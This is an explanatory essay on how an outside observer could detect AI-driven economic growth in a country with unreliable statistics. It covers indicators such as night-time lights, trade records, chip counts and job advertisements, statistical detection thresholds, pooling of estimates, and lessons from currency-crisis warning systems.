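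Some of the weakness in the job market for young graduates has little to do with exposure to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes it to low hiring across the whole economy and notes that the information sector employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) examined companies' job advertisements after the release of Claude Code 2.0, an AI programming agent. After controlling for industry and nine company characteristics, it found that standard measures of exposure generally did not predict which companies would post more or fewer advertisements.

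Interest rates and overhiring probably started the decline, and AI is probably part of the reason it has continued since 2025. This finding concerns who gets hired. Payroll data show no economy-wide displacement, with total employment up about 6 percent since November 2022.

Prices and profits can't yet distinguish AI from other causes of growth. Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and software have become more expensive, enough to raise headline inflation, which fits a building boom better than a surge in what companies can produce. The rise in software prices may partly reflect new AI features. Capital's share of income has risen, but it was rising before generative AI, and a commodity boom would also raise it because mines and oil fields need few workers.

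### Testing without good data

The exposure test is the first to fail in a country with bad data, because it needs trustworthy output figures by industry or region. Where officials reward AI investment, local governments will exaggerate output in the same industries that the test treats as exposed. A false boom would then look like proof of AI-driven growth. The import subtraction is more reliable, because partner countries record the servers and chips they sell.

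An observer can collect job advertisements from private websites and compare occupations whose work AI could do with other occupations, separately for beginners and experienced workers. In American industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it was almost unchanged in the whole economy. Advertisements are a weaker signal than payrolls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI may lead employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling. A website may also lose customers to a rival, so the observer should use several sites and compare only relative changes between occupations.

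Published company accounts allow a rough test of productivity where companies report their wage bills, especially if the companies are listed abroad and have to satisfy foreign regulators. Value added is wages plus profits plus depreciation. For example, a software firm might have wages of 60, and profits and depreciation totaling 40. Two years later, with the same staff and prices, it reports 63 and 57. Its value added has risen from 100 to 120, and capital's share from 40 to 47.5 percent. If firms in industries exposed to AI show this pattern and others don't, AI is a plausible cause, though a subsidy or a new monopoly could also produce it. Spending figures are harder to interpret. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, so its total investment is a poor measure of its spending on AI.

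Partner countries' trade data often include quantities as well as values, which gives an export price for each good. Falling prices alone don't show that production has become cheaper, because weak demand at home also pushes firms to sell abroad at lower prices. If prices fall while profit margins hold and volumes rise, production has probably become cheaper. If margins collapse too, the country more likely has a glut. Cheaper production could also come from cheaper energy or ordinary machinery, and customs data miss most of the work AI does, which is in services. Soto and colleagues instead use Korean export prices as a guide to the cost of AI equipment, since Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70 percent of the world's main type of computer memory. Rising Korean prices suggest a worldwide AI building boom but don't show which country is driving it.

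**Similar countries.** Comparison can remove causes that several countries share, such as world demand or an oil shock. The observer chooses a weighted mix of countries whose growth matched the suspect country's before AI mattered, and then calculates

gap = growth of the country − weighted average growth of the comparison countries

Suppose outside estimates show that the country's growth has risen from 4 to 7 percent. Three comparison countries, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, also used to average 4 percent. They now grow by 5, 4.5 and 6 percent, for a weighted average of 5.05. About one of the three extra points is therefore shared with the comparison countries, leaving about two unexplained. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the observer repeats the calculation with each comparison country in place of the suspected one. Even with ten comparison countries, the suspected country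 would have a one-in-eleven chance of showing the largest gap by luck alone.

AI spreads across borders, so the comparison countries will be using it too, and the difference in growth measures only the suspect country's extra gain. Countries with little access to chips or foreign AI services give a clearer comparison, but they also tend to differ in trade and politics. One way around this is to compare the same industries in each country, using trading partners' import records. If the industries best placed to use AI grow faster than other industries in the suspect country but not elsewhere, a credit boom is a poor explanation, unless the government steered loans to those industries.

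## Combining the evidence and setting an alarm

A country's estimated growth may rise two percentage points above that of similar countries because of AI, or only because the estimates are wrong. The larger the errors in the estimates, the longer an observer has to wait to find out which. The observer can calculate in advance which accelerations are worth looking for.

### How large a rise has to be

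Suppose an outside estimate of one year's growth has a standard error of two points, so that about two thirds of such estimates fall within two points of the truth. The observer averages n years from before AI mattered and n years from after, and subtracts one average from the other. *Sample size and design for continuous outcomes*, a set of statistics notes, gives the standard error of a difference between two means, which here becomes

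standard error of the change = √(2²/n + 2²/n) = 2 × √(2/n)

A rise of δ points stands out at two standard errors when δ = 2 × 2 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives

n = 32 / δ²

Detecting a one-point rise therefore takes 32 years of data on each side of it. Detecting a ten-point rise takes about a third of a year, so the first full year is enough.

Even this is optimistic, because if the true rise is exactly two standard errors, random error will push the estimate below that threshold half the time. An 80 percent chance of crossing it requires a true rise of 2.8 standard errors, so the formula becomes about 63/δ².

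| Rise in growth | Years on each side, even chance of detection | Years on each side, 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 63 |
| 2 points | 8 | 16 |
| 3 points | 4 | 7 |
| 5 points | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

Waiting longer does not always help. With errors of this size, m years of data from before AI mattered and n years from after can reveal a one-point rise only if 1/m + 1/n is at most 1/16. The modern satellite record has only about ten years of data from before AI mattered, so 1/m alone is about 1/10, which exceeds 1/16 no matter how many later years are added.

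The formulas also assume that each year's error is independent of the last, which is rarely true. A country that spends five years replacing its street lamps will look too dark in all five. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) works out the effect for measurements of ozone and ultraviolet radiation. If φ is the correlation between one error and the next, the standard error of a long average grows by a factor of about √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), which is 1.7 at φ = 0.5. The years needed grow with the square of that factor, so the 32 years become about 95. The four years for a three-point rise become eight. A constant error does no harm because it cancels in the subtraction, so a government that has always overstated growth by two points does not hide a rise by continuing to do so.

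Observers also have to estimate φ, usually from a short record. For one Japanese ozone station, Weatherhead and colleagues put the time needed to detect a trend at about 14 years. If they had estimated φ from two years of data, their estimate of the detection time could have been from 9 to 20 years. They add that a change of instrument can lengthen the detection time by 50 percent or more, which is a reason not to splice two satellite records unnecessarily.

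Gradual change is harder to detect than a sudden rise. If the growth rate rises by 0.3 percentage points every year and the observer has no earlier record for comparison, their formula, adapted to one reading a year, gives a detection time of about 18 years. By then the growth rate would be more than five points higher.

Better data shorten the wait considerably. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) models American productivity as following one of two trend rates, 1.3 or 3.0 percent a year. Tested on the figures available at the time, the model detected the shifts of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. It is faster than the formula above because it uses quarterly data, includes wages and consumption, and considers only two possible trends. It also gave several false signals, mostly around recessions. An observer of a closed country would probably be slower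 and make more mistakes.

### Pooling the estimates

Several estimates together have a smaller error than any one of them, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. The first step is to express each as average growth over the same years, with a standard error. The observer then weights each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the squared standard error:

pooled estimate = sum of (estimate / error²) / sum of (1 / error²)

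pooled error = 1 / √(sum of 1 / error²)

The weighted average of official growth and lights is this formula applied to two sources. Averaging does not reduce errors that sources share. If several sources share an error of size c, the observer pools them using only their separate errors, then adds c² to the squared error of the result.

As an example, an invented country's growth averaged 4 percent before AI affected the economy. The figures below are averages for the latest five years.

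| Source | Growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Night-time lights | 5.0 | 2.0, plus the shared error |
| Activity index | 6.5 | 1.0, plus the shared error |

Weighting the lights estimate of 5.0 percent and the index estimate of 6.5 percent by their precisions, 0.25 and 1, gives combined growth of (0.25 × 5.0 + 1 × 6.5)/1.25, or 6.2 percent. If their errors were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 points. But a building boom inflates both estimates, and neither captures growth in services. If this shared error has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the combined standard error is √(0.8 + 1.44), or 1.5 points.

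Before adding the official figure, the observer should check that it is compatible with the outside estimate. The gap is 2.2 points and its standard error is √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5, so the two could easily differ this much by chance. Pooling the two estimates gives 5.4 percent, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

The next step is to compare this with the three hypotheses, for which the observer needs g, the growth the country would have had without AI. If credit, trade and other ordinary causes could have moved g by about 0.9 points either way, the total error becomes √(1.2² + 0.9²), or 1.5. With bell-shaped errors, each hypothesis then gets a likelihood:

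likelihood = exp(−(pooled estimate − predicted growth)² / (2 × total error²))

The no-change hypothesis predicts 4 percent and has a likelihood of 0.647. The moderate-rise hypothesis predicts 5 percent and has a likelihood of 0.965. The explosive-growth hypothesis predicts at least 20 percent, and its likelihood is practically zero.

Suppose the observer had started with probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent. Multiplying each by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 100 gives 65 percent for no change and 35 percent for a moderate rise. The evidence has raised the probability of a moderate rise by only ten percentage points.

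The observer has to judge how probable the count of AI capacity would be under each hypothesis, because the count is not itself an estimate of growth. Suppose the country has 600,000 H100-equivalents, four times as many as two years earlier. The probability of a stock this large might be 30 percent if AI has not changed growth, since many countries might buy chips and get little from them, and 60 percent if AI has added a percentage point to growth. Multiplying again puts the probability of no change at 48 percent and that of a moderate rise at 52 percent.

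The verdict moves when one input changes:

| Input changed | Pooled growth | No change | Moderate rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 48% | 52% |
| Activity index at 3.5 instead of 6.5 | 3.9 | 65% | 35% |
| Very few chips | 5.4 | 90% | 10% |
| Shared error ignored | 5.8 | 36% | 64% |
| Starting probabilities of 50, 45 and 5 | 5.4 | 27% | 73% |

The third row assumes a 50 percent chance of finding a very small stock of chips if growth has not changed and a 10 percent chance if it has risen moderately. The second figure is not lower because the country could rent computing abroad. Finding so few chips changes the conclusion far more than a three-point change in the activity index does. The last row shows that two careful observers with the same data can disagree about whether AI has raised growth at all. For a moderate rise, their starting beliefs matter as much as most of the measurements,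 so they should state those beliefs along with the result.

Checking for compatibility is essential when the outside estimates show dramatic growth. Suppose lights imply growth of 18 percent and the index 21.5, while the official figure stays at 4. Pooling all three gives 14.8 percent, which matches none of the sources or hypotheses. The gap between the outside estimate and the official figure is almost seven standard errors, so one of them must be badly wrong. The observer should find out which instead of averaging them. Similarly, a pooled estimate of 9 percent with an error of 1.5 would fit none of the three hypotheses, but the formula would still give most of the probability to a moderate rise because it fits least badly. The country would more likely be moving from ordinary to explosive growth.

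Assuming bell-shaped errors also makes extreme results look more certain than they are. Sensors fail and analysts misread buildings, so it is sensible to reserve about 1% probability for several methods failing together.

The following year, these probabilities become the new starting point. *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index* describes how James Hamilton uses the same reasoning to identify American recessions. In his model, growth averages 3.9 percent in expansions and −1.5 percent in recessions. A single quarter's growth is weak evidence, since 19 of 45 recession quarters had some growth. But recessions tend to last, so taking the previous quarter into account helps a great deal. With his published parameters, a quarter of zero growth implies a 10 percent chance of recession if the economy was certainly expanding in the previous quarter, and 81 percent if it was certainly in recession.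 Growth regimes last even longer, so the gain from carrying probabilities forward should be larger. But the observer must update only on the new year's data, because using a fresh five-year average each year would count the same four years again.

### What each indicator contributes

The invented country had four inputs. A real observer has more to choose from, and should choose them to fail in different ways.

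| Indicator | Usual delay | Coverage | Who could falsify it | Route it catches best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official GDP | Weeks to months | Nearly every country | The government | All, if honest | Free services, AI bought as an input |
| Night-time lights | Months | Worldwide | Almost nobody, though new lamps mislead | Robots and factories | Services and farms |
| Official electricity and freight | About a month | Most countries | The government | Robots and factories | Most services |
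| Partner-country trade data | One to three months | Countries that trade openly | Traders who reroute goods | Data-center investment, robots and factories | Services, goods made and sold at home |
| Images of data centers | Days to months | Sites somebody has found | Owners who hide sites | Data-center investment | Small sites, what the chips do |
| Chip counts | Months | The few large chipmakers | Smugglers, secretive chipmakers | Data-center investment | Computing rented abroad |
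| Token counts and AI revenue | Months | A few countries | Governments and AI companies | Cheaper services | The value of the work |
| Job advertisements and company accounts | Weeks to a year | Countries with private websites or listed firms | Employers | Cheaper services | Output itself |
| Test scores of AI models | Months | Released models | Companies that hold models back | Automated research | Secret models |
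| Real interest rates | None | Open bond markets | Governments that control banks | Any, in advance | Who will receive the gains |

Growth from cheaper services is the easiest to hide because the evidence for it comes mostly from companies and officials in the country itself. The evidence for physical growth comes from satellite images, night-time lights and foreign customs records, which no single government controls.

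### Concealment and gaming

An indicator is most trustworthy when nobody knows it is in use. *In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (Bussière, 2013) summarizes this general problem, known as Goodhart's law, as the tendency of an indicator to stop being useful once it serves policy. Electricity and freight figures were a good check on Chinese GDP partly because officials had less reason to adjust them. Once foreign analysts publicly cite those figures, a government that wants to look strong, or weak, has a reason to adjust them too.

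The cost of faking electricity use depends on who keeps the record. Actually using an extra 100 TWh, about 1 percent of China's total, would cost about $5 billion a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour, but adding 100 TWh to a published table costs nothing. An official total that comes only from a ministry is therefore cheap to fake, while heat from power plants, coal deliveries by foreign ships and the size of substations are not. An observer who wants to use electricity data should check the official total against these physical signs for a sample of plants.

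Partner-country trade data are expensive to fake because the partner country keeps its own record of each sale. To appear to import more, a country has to pay foreign firms for real goods or persuade foreign customs offices to falsify their records. To appear to import less, it needs smugglers or middlemen, who charge a fee and leave traces in the trade data of third countries.

Data centers are easier to hide than power plants. A government could spread one gigawatt of computing over 200 sites of 5 MW each, in buildings that look like ordinary offices or warehouses. Spreading sites out this way would raise costs, and it would suit running models better than training large ones, which needs many chips working closely together. Chip counts would still include these chips unless they were smuggled or made secretly at home. A government that wanted to look stronger could build decoys. At the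 prices that Epoch AI uses, an empty shell with working fans would cost about a third as much as a real data center. Checking for heat and comparing the sites with chip supplies would expose most decoys.

Satellite images can become unavailable. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See*, a New York Times opinion video, Ballinger and Toombs (2026) describe a blackout of high-quality commercial images of the Middle East for much of 2026. Ballinger, who monitors conflicts from satellite images, says that the American government pressed private companies to restrict them, and that the companies listened because it is their biggest customer. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet Labs was restoring its Middle East imagery. Because the pressure came from the companies' own government, not the countries pictured, an observer should have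 suppliers in more than one country. The observer should also buy images of important sites regularly, before they are needed, and keep copies. Free European images would still show large construction, but not cooling fans.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when no single person could have faked all of them. Suppose each of two indicators gives a false sign of acceleration 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both do so 1 percent of the time. If the same ministry publishes both, they could do so together close to 10 percent of the time, and the second indicator would add almost nothing. Observers should therefore group their indicators by who controls the record, and count groups instead of indicators. Electricity, freight, retail sales and official GDP may make up one group. Foreign customs records are a second, satellite images a third, and the accounts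 of companies listed abroad a fourth. Observers can also repeat the calculation with each group left out in turn, to see whether the verdict depends on one group and is therefore only as reliable as that group.

### What crisis warnings show about false alarms

Economists built similar alarms in the 1990s, when several teams tried to predict currency crises, in which a country's exchange rate collapses or its central bank uses up its reserves. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed watching monthly indicators such as exports and the exchange rate. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months. They set the thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises.

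Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how well this system and two others would have served someone in late 1996, just before the Asian financial crisis. They fitted each model only to earlier data and then compared its forecasts with events. Two of the three failed to provide useful forecasts. The system of Kaminsky and colleagues did better, with results that depended on where Berg and Pattillo set the alarm:

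| Alarm when the estimated chance of crisis exceeds | Alarms | False alarms | Share of pre-crisis months caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6 | 17% | 4% |
| 25 percent | 83 | 63% | 25% |

Moving the cut-off only exchanged one kind of error for another. The warnings were still informative, since a crisis followed 37 percent of the alarms at the lower cut-off and 24 percent of the months without an alarm. The system was somewhat better at ranking countries by the severity of their crises than at predicting when the crises would happen. Through 1996 it gave Thailand and Indonesia, two of the countries hit hardest, a crisis risk below 17 percent.

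Later results were similar. In *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises*, a summary for general readers, Berg and Pattillo (2000) report that the best of four models caught half of the crises in the data used to build it and a third of those outside that data. More than half of the alarms from all the models were false. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison extended the system of Kaminsky and colleagues and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. IMF staff had also been running models live since 1999. In *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005) report that one long-horizon model beat guesswork, credit ratings and the risk scores of private analysts, while two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did badly.

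Bussière thinks economists have drawn too harsh a lesson from this record. Models' forecasts are easy to score, while experts' judgments rarely are scored, so the comparison is biased against models. He applied a simple model, built years before, to the currency turmoil of late 2008. The model used short-term debt relative to reserves, the current account balance and the overvaluation of the currency. Countries with bad readings tended to suffer most, but the model missed the pressure on Malaysia and predicted worse crises in Turkey and Hungary than occurred. He argues that such errors are useful because they show where the explanation is incomplete. This is a good reason to keep checking forecasts against outcomes, but it doesn't make false alarms less frequent.

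An alarm for AI-driven growth has two disadvantages compared with the crisis models. The first is that accelerations are rarer than crises. More than a quarter of the months in Berg and Pattillo's test preceded a crisis. Suppose that in any year only 5 percent of the countries under watch are beginning a real acceleration, and that a test catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 countries, it would give 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70 percent of its alarms would be false, even though the test is far better than any of the crisis models.

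The other difficulty is that crisis models were fitted to dozens of past crises, but there is no past case of explosive growth caused by AI. Observers can still measure the false alarm rate by running the whole procedure on data from many countries for the years before about 2020, when AI cannot have caused an acceleration. Every alarm would be false, and would probably reflect a credit boom, a recovery or a change in statistical method. Observers can estimate the detection rate only by adding an invented acceleration to real data, so the estimate depends on guesses about what AI-driven growth would look like.

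### Where to set the alarm

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise in growth. An observer who tests 30 countries once a year, and sounds the alarm when growth is two standard errors above trend, will get about seven false alarms in ten years by chance, if each year's test is independent. Raising the threshold to three standard errors cuts this to less than one. But the number of years needed becomes 72/δ², so detecting a three-point rise takes eight years of data on each side of the rise instead of four.

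The right threshold depends on what the errors cost. If a false alarm costs C and a missed acceleration costs L, sounding the alarm is worthwhile when its probability exceeds

p = C / (C + L)

Missing a moderate rise in growth may be about as harmful as a false alarm, which would put the threshold for raising an alarm at a probability of 50 percent. If missing explosive growth in a rival country would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for that hypothesis is 10 percent. A false alarm could still lead a government to speed up its own AI program, so the first response to an alarm should be to check the evidence.

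These considerations suggest three levels, which any user should adjust:

| Level | Rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The combined probability of a moderate rise and explosive growth passes 50 percent | Buy more images, look for rival causes |
| Alert | It stays above 67 percent for two yearly updates, and above 50 percent when any one group of sources is left out | Publish, revise growth forecasts |
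| Alarm | The probability of explosive growth passes 10 percent, with two independent groups agreeing | Recheck every source within weeks, inform governments |

The invented country, at 52 percent, would be on watch. Even a higher figure would not put it on alert if the result still depended on the chip count. Without the chip count, the probability of a moderate rise falls to 35 percent.

The 67 percent comes from Hamilton, who declares a recession when his index rises above that level and declares it over only when the index falls below 33 percent. The gap keeps his verdict from switching back and forth. He also waits one quarter for revised figures before publishing each value, and never changes a value afterwards. These precautions make his declarations credible but slow. He announced in January 2009 that a recession had begun in the last quarter of 2007, and in July 2020 that one had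 begun in the first quarter of that year. However, in a simulation using the figures as reported at the time, the rule signalled the end of the 2001 recession in August 2002, almost a year before the official committee declared it.

Observers have to fix such rules before seeing the data. Berg and Pattillo describe a later version of one failed model that seemed to predict the 1997 crises well, but its success depended on several apparently small changes its author had made. A fixed rule still needs a provision for extraordinary events. The collapse of output in the spring of 2020 distorted Hamilton's estimates so badly that he stopped updating the parameters, a reasonable change that he announced and explained.

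Data revisions can change a verdict as much as real events can. In August 2024 the Cleveland Fed's model still indicated that American productivity was on its slow trend. In November, after a revision added 0.21 points a year to productivity growth since 2019 and even more to consumption and wages, the model gave a 41 percent chance of the fast trend. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimated a 57 percent chance of a high-growth period at the end of 2025 based on output per hour, but 21 percent based on total factor productivity. When its model was rerun with data only up to 1997, the productivity boom of the 1990s, which looks obvious today, was far from certain. Observers should therefore save every version of every series, test their rules on the figures as first published, and record whether new events or revised figures caused each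 change of verdict. For satellite estimates, sites discovered late count as revisions.

Some researchers object to automatic alarms altogether. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that the value of AI indicators lies in structuring assessment and giving people a shared vocabulary, "not in pre-committing to specific responses". The poor record of crisis models supports this view. But if everything is left to judgment, analysts can always find a reason to dismiss this year's reading. A rule can address both concerns if it triggers an investigation with a deadline and leaves the policy response open.

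Publishing the rule also has a drawback. Berg and Pattillo note that a successful warning system might stop working once it is public, because governments would react to it. With currency crises that could be good, as the warning might prevent the crisis. But a government that wanted to hide its AI growth would react by altering whatever the rule measures. One compromise is to publish the method and thresholds, keep some of the sites and series secret, and deposit a dated copy of the full list with an outside institution that can later confirm what was on it.

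### What silence means

If the alarm does not sound, growth may not have accelerated, or the observer may have been unable to detect the acceleration. To tell these apart, the observer has to calculate how often the alarm would sound if growth had accelerated.

In the invented country, the total error was 1.5 points, so an alarm set at two standard errors requires an estimate three points above trend. If growth has risen by one point, the alarm sounds only 9 percent of the time. The absence of an alarm is then almost as likely with the rise as without it, so an observer who began with a 25 percent chance of a one-point rise should still put it at 24 percent. The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence against a three-point rise, lowering a 25 percent chance to 15. Growth of 20 percent would trigger the alarm practically every time, so the absence of an alarm rules it out, at least for growth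 that would show up in lights and activity data.

Each update should therefore state the smallest rise that the observer would probably have seen, which is about 2.8 times the total error. In the invented country, an observer with all the sources would probably have seen a rise of 4.2 points. If the government stopped publishing the activity data and the official figure lost all credibility, the observer would have only the lights, with a total error of 2.5 points and a smallest visible rise of 7 points. The growth estimate might not change, but a warning system that reported only "no alarm" in both cases would hide the loss of sensitivity. When the smallest visible rise exceeds a limit chosen in advance, say 5 points, the status should change from "no acceleration" to "unable to tell".

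Each route to growth also needs to be assessed separately, because flat night-time lights and freight are evidence against a boom in factories but not against one in AI services. The observer of the invented country could reasonably report that physical output is unlikely to have risen by more than about four points, and that outsiders cannot tell whether services have accelerated without usable token counts, company accounts or job advertisements.
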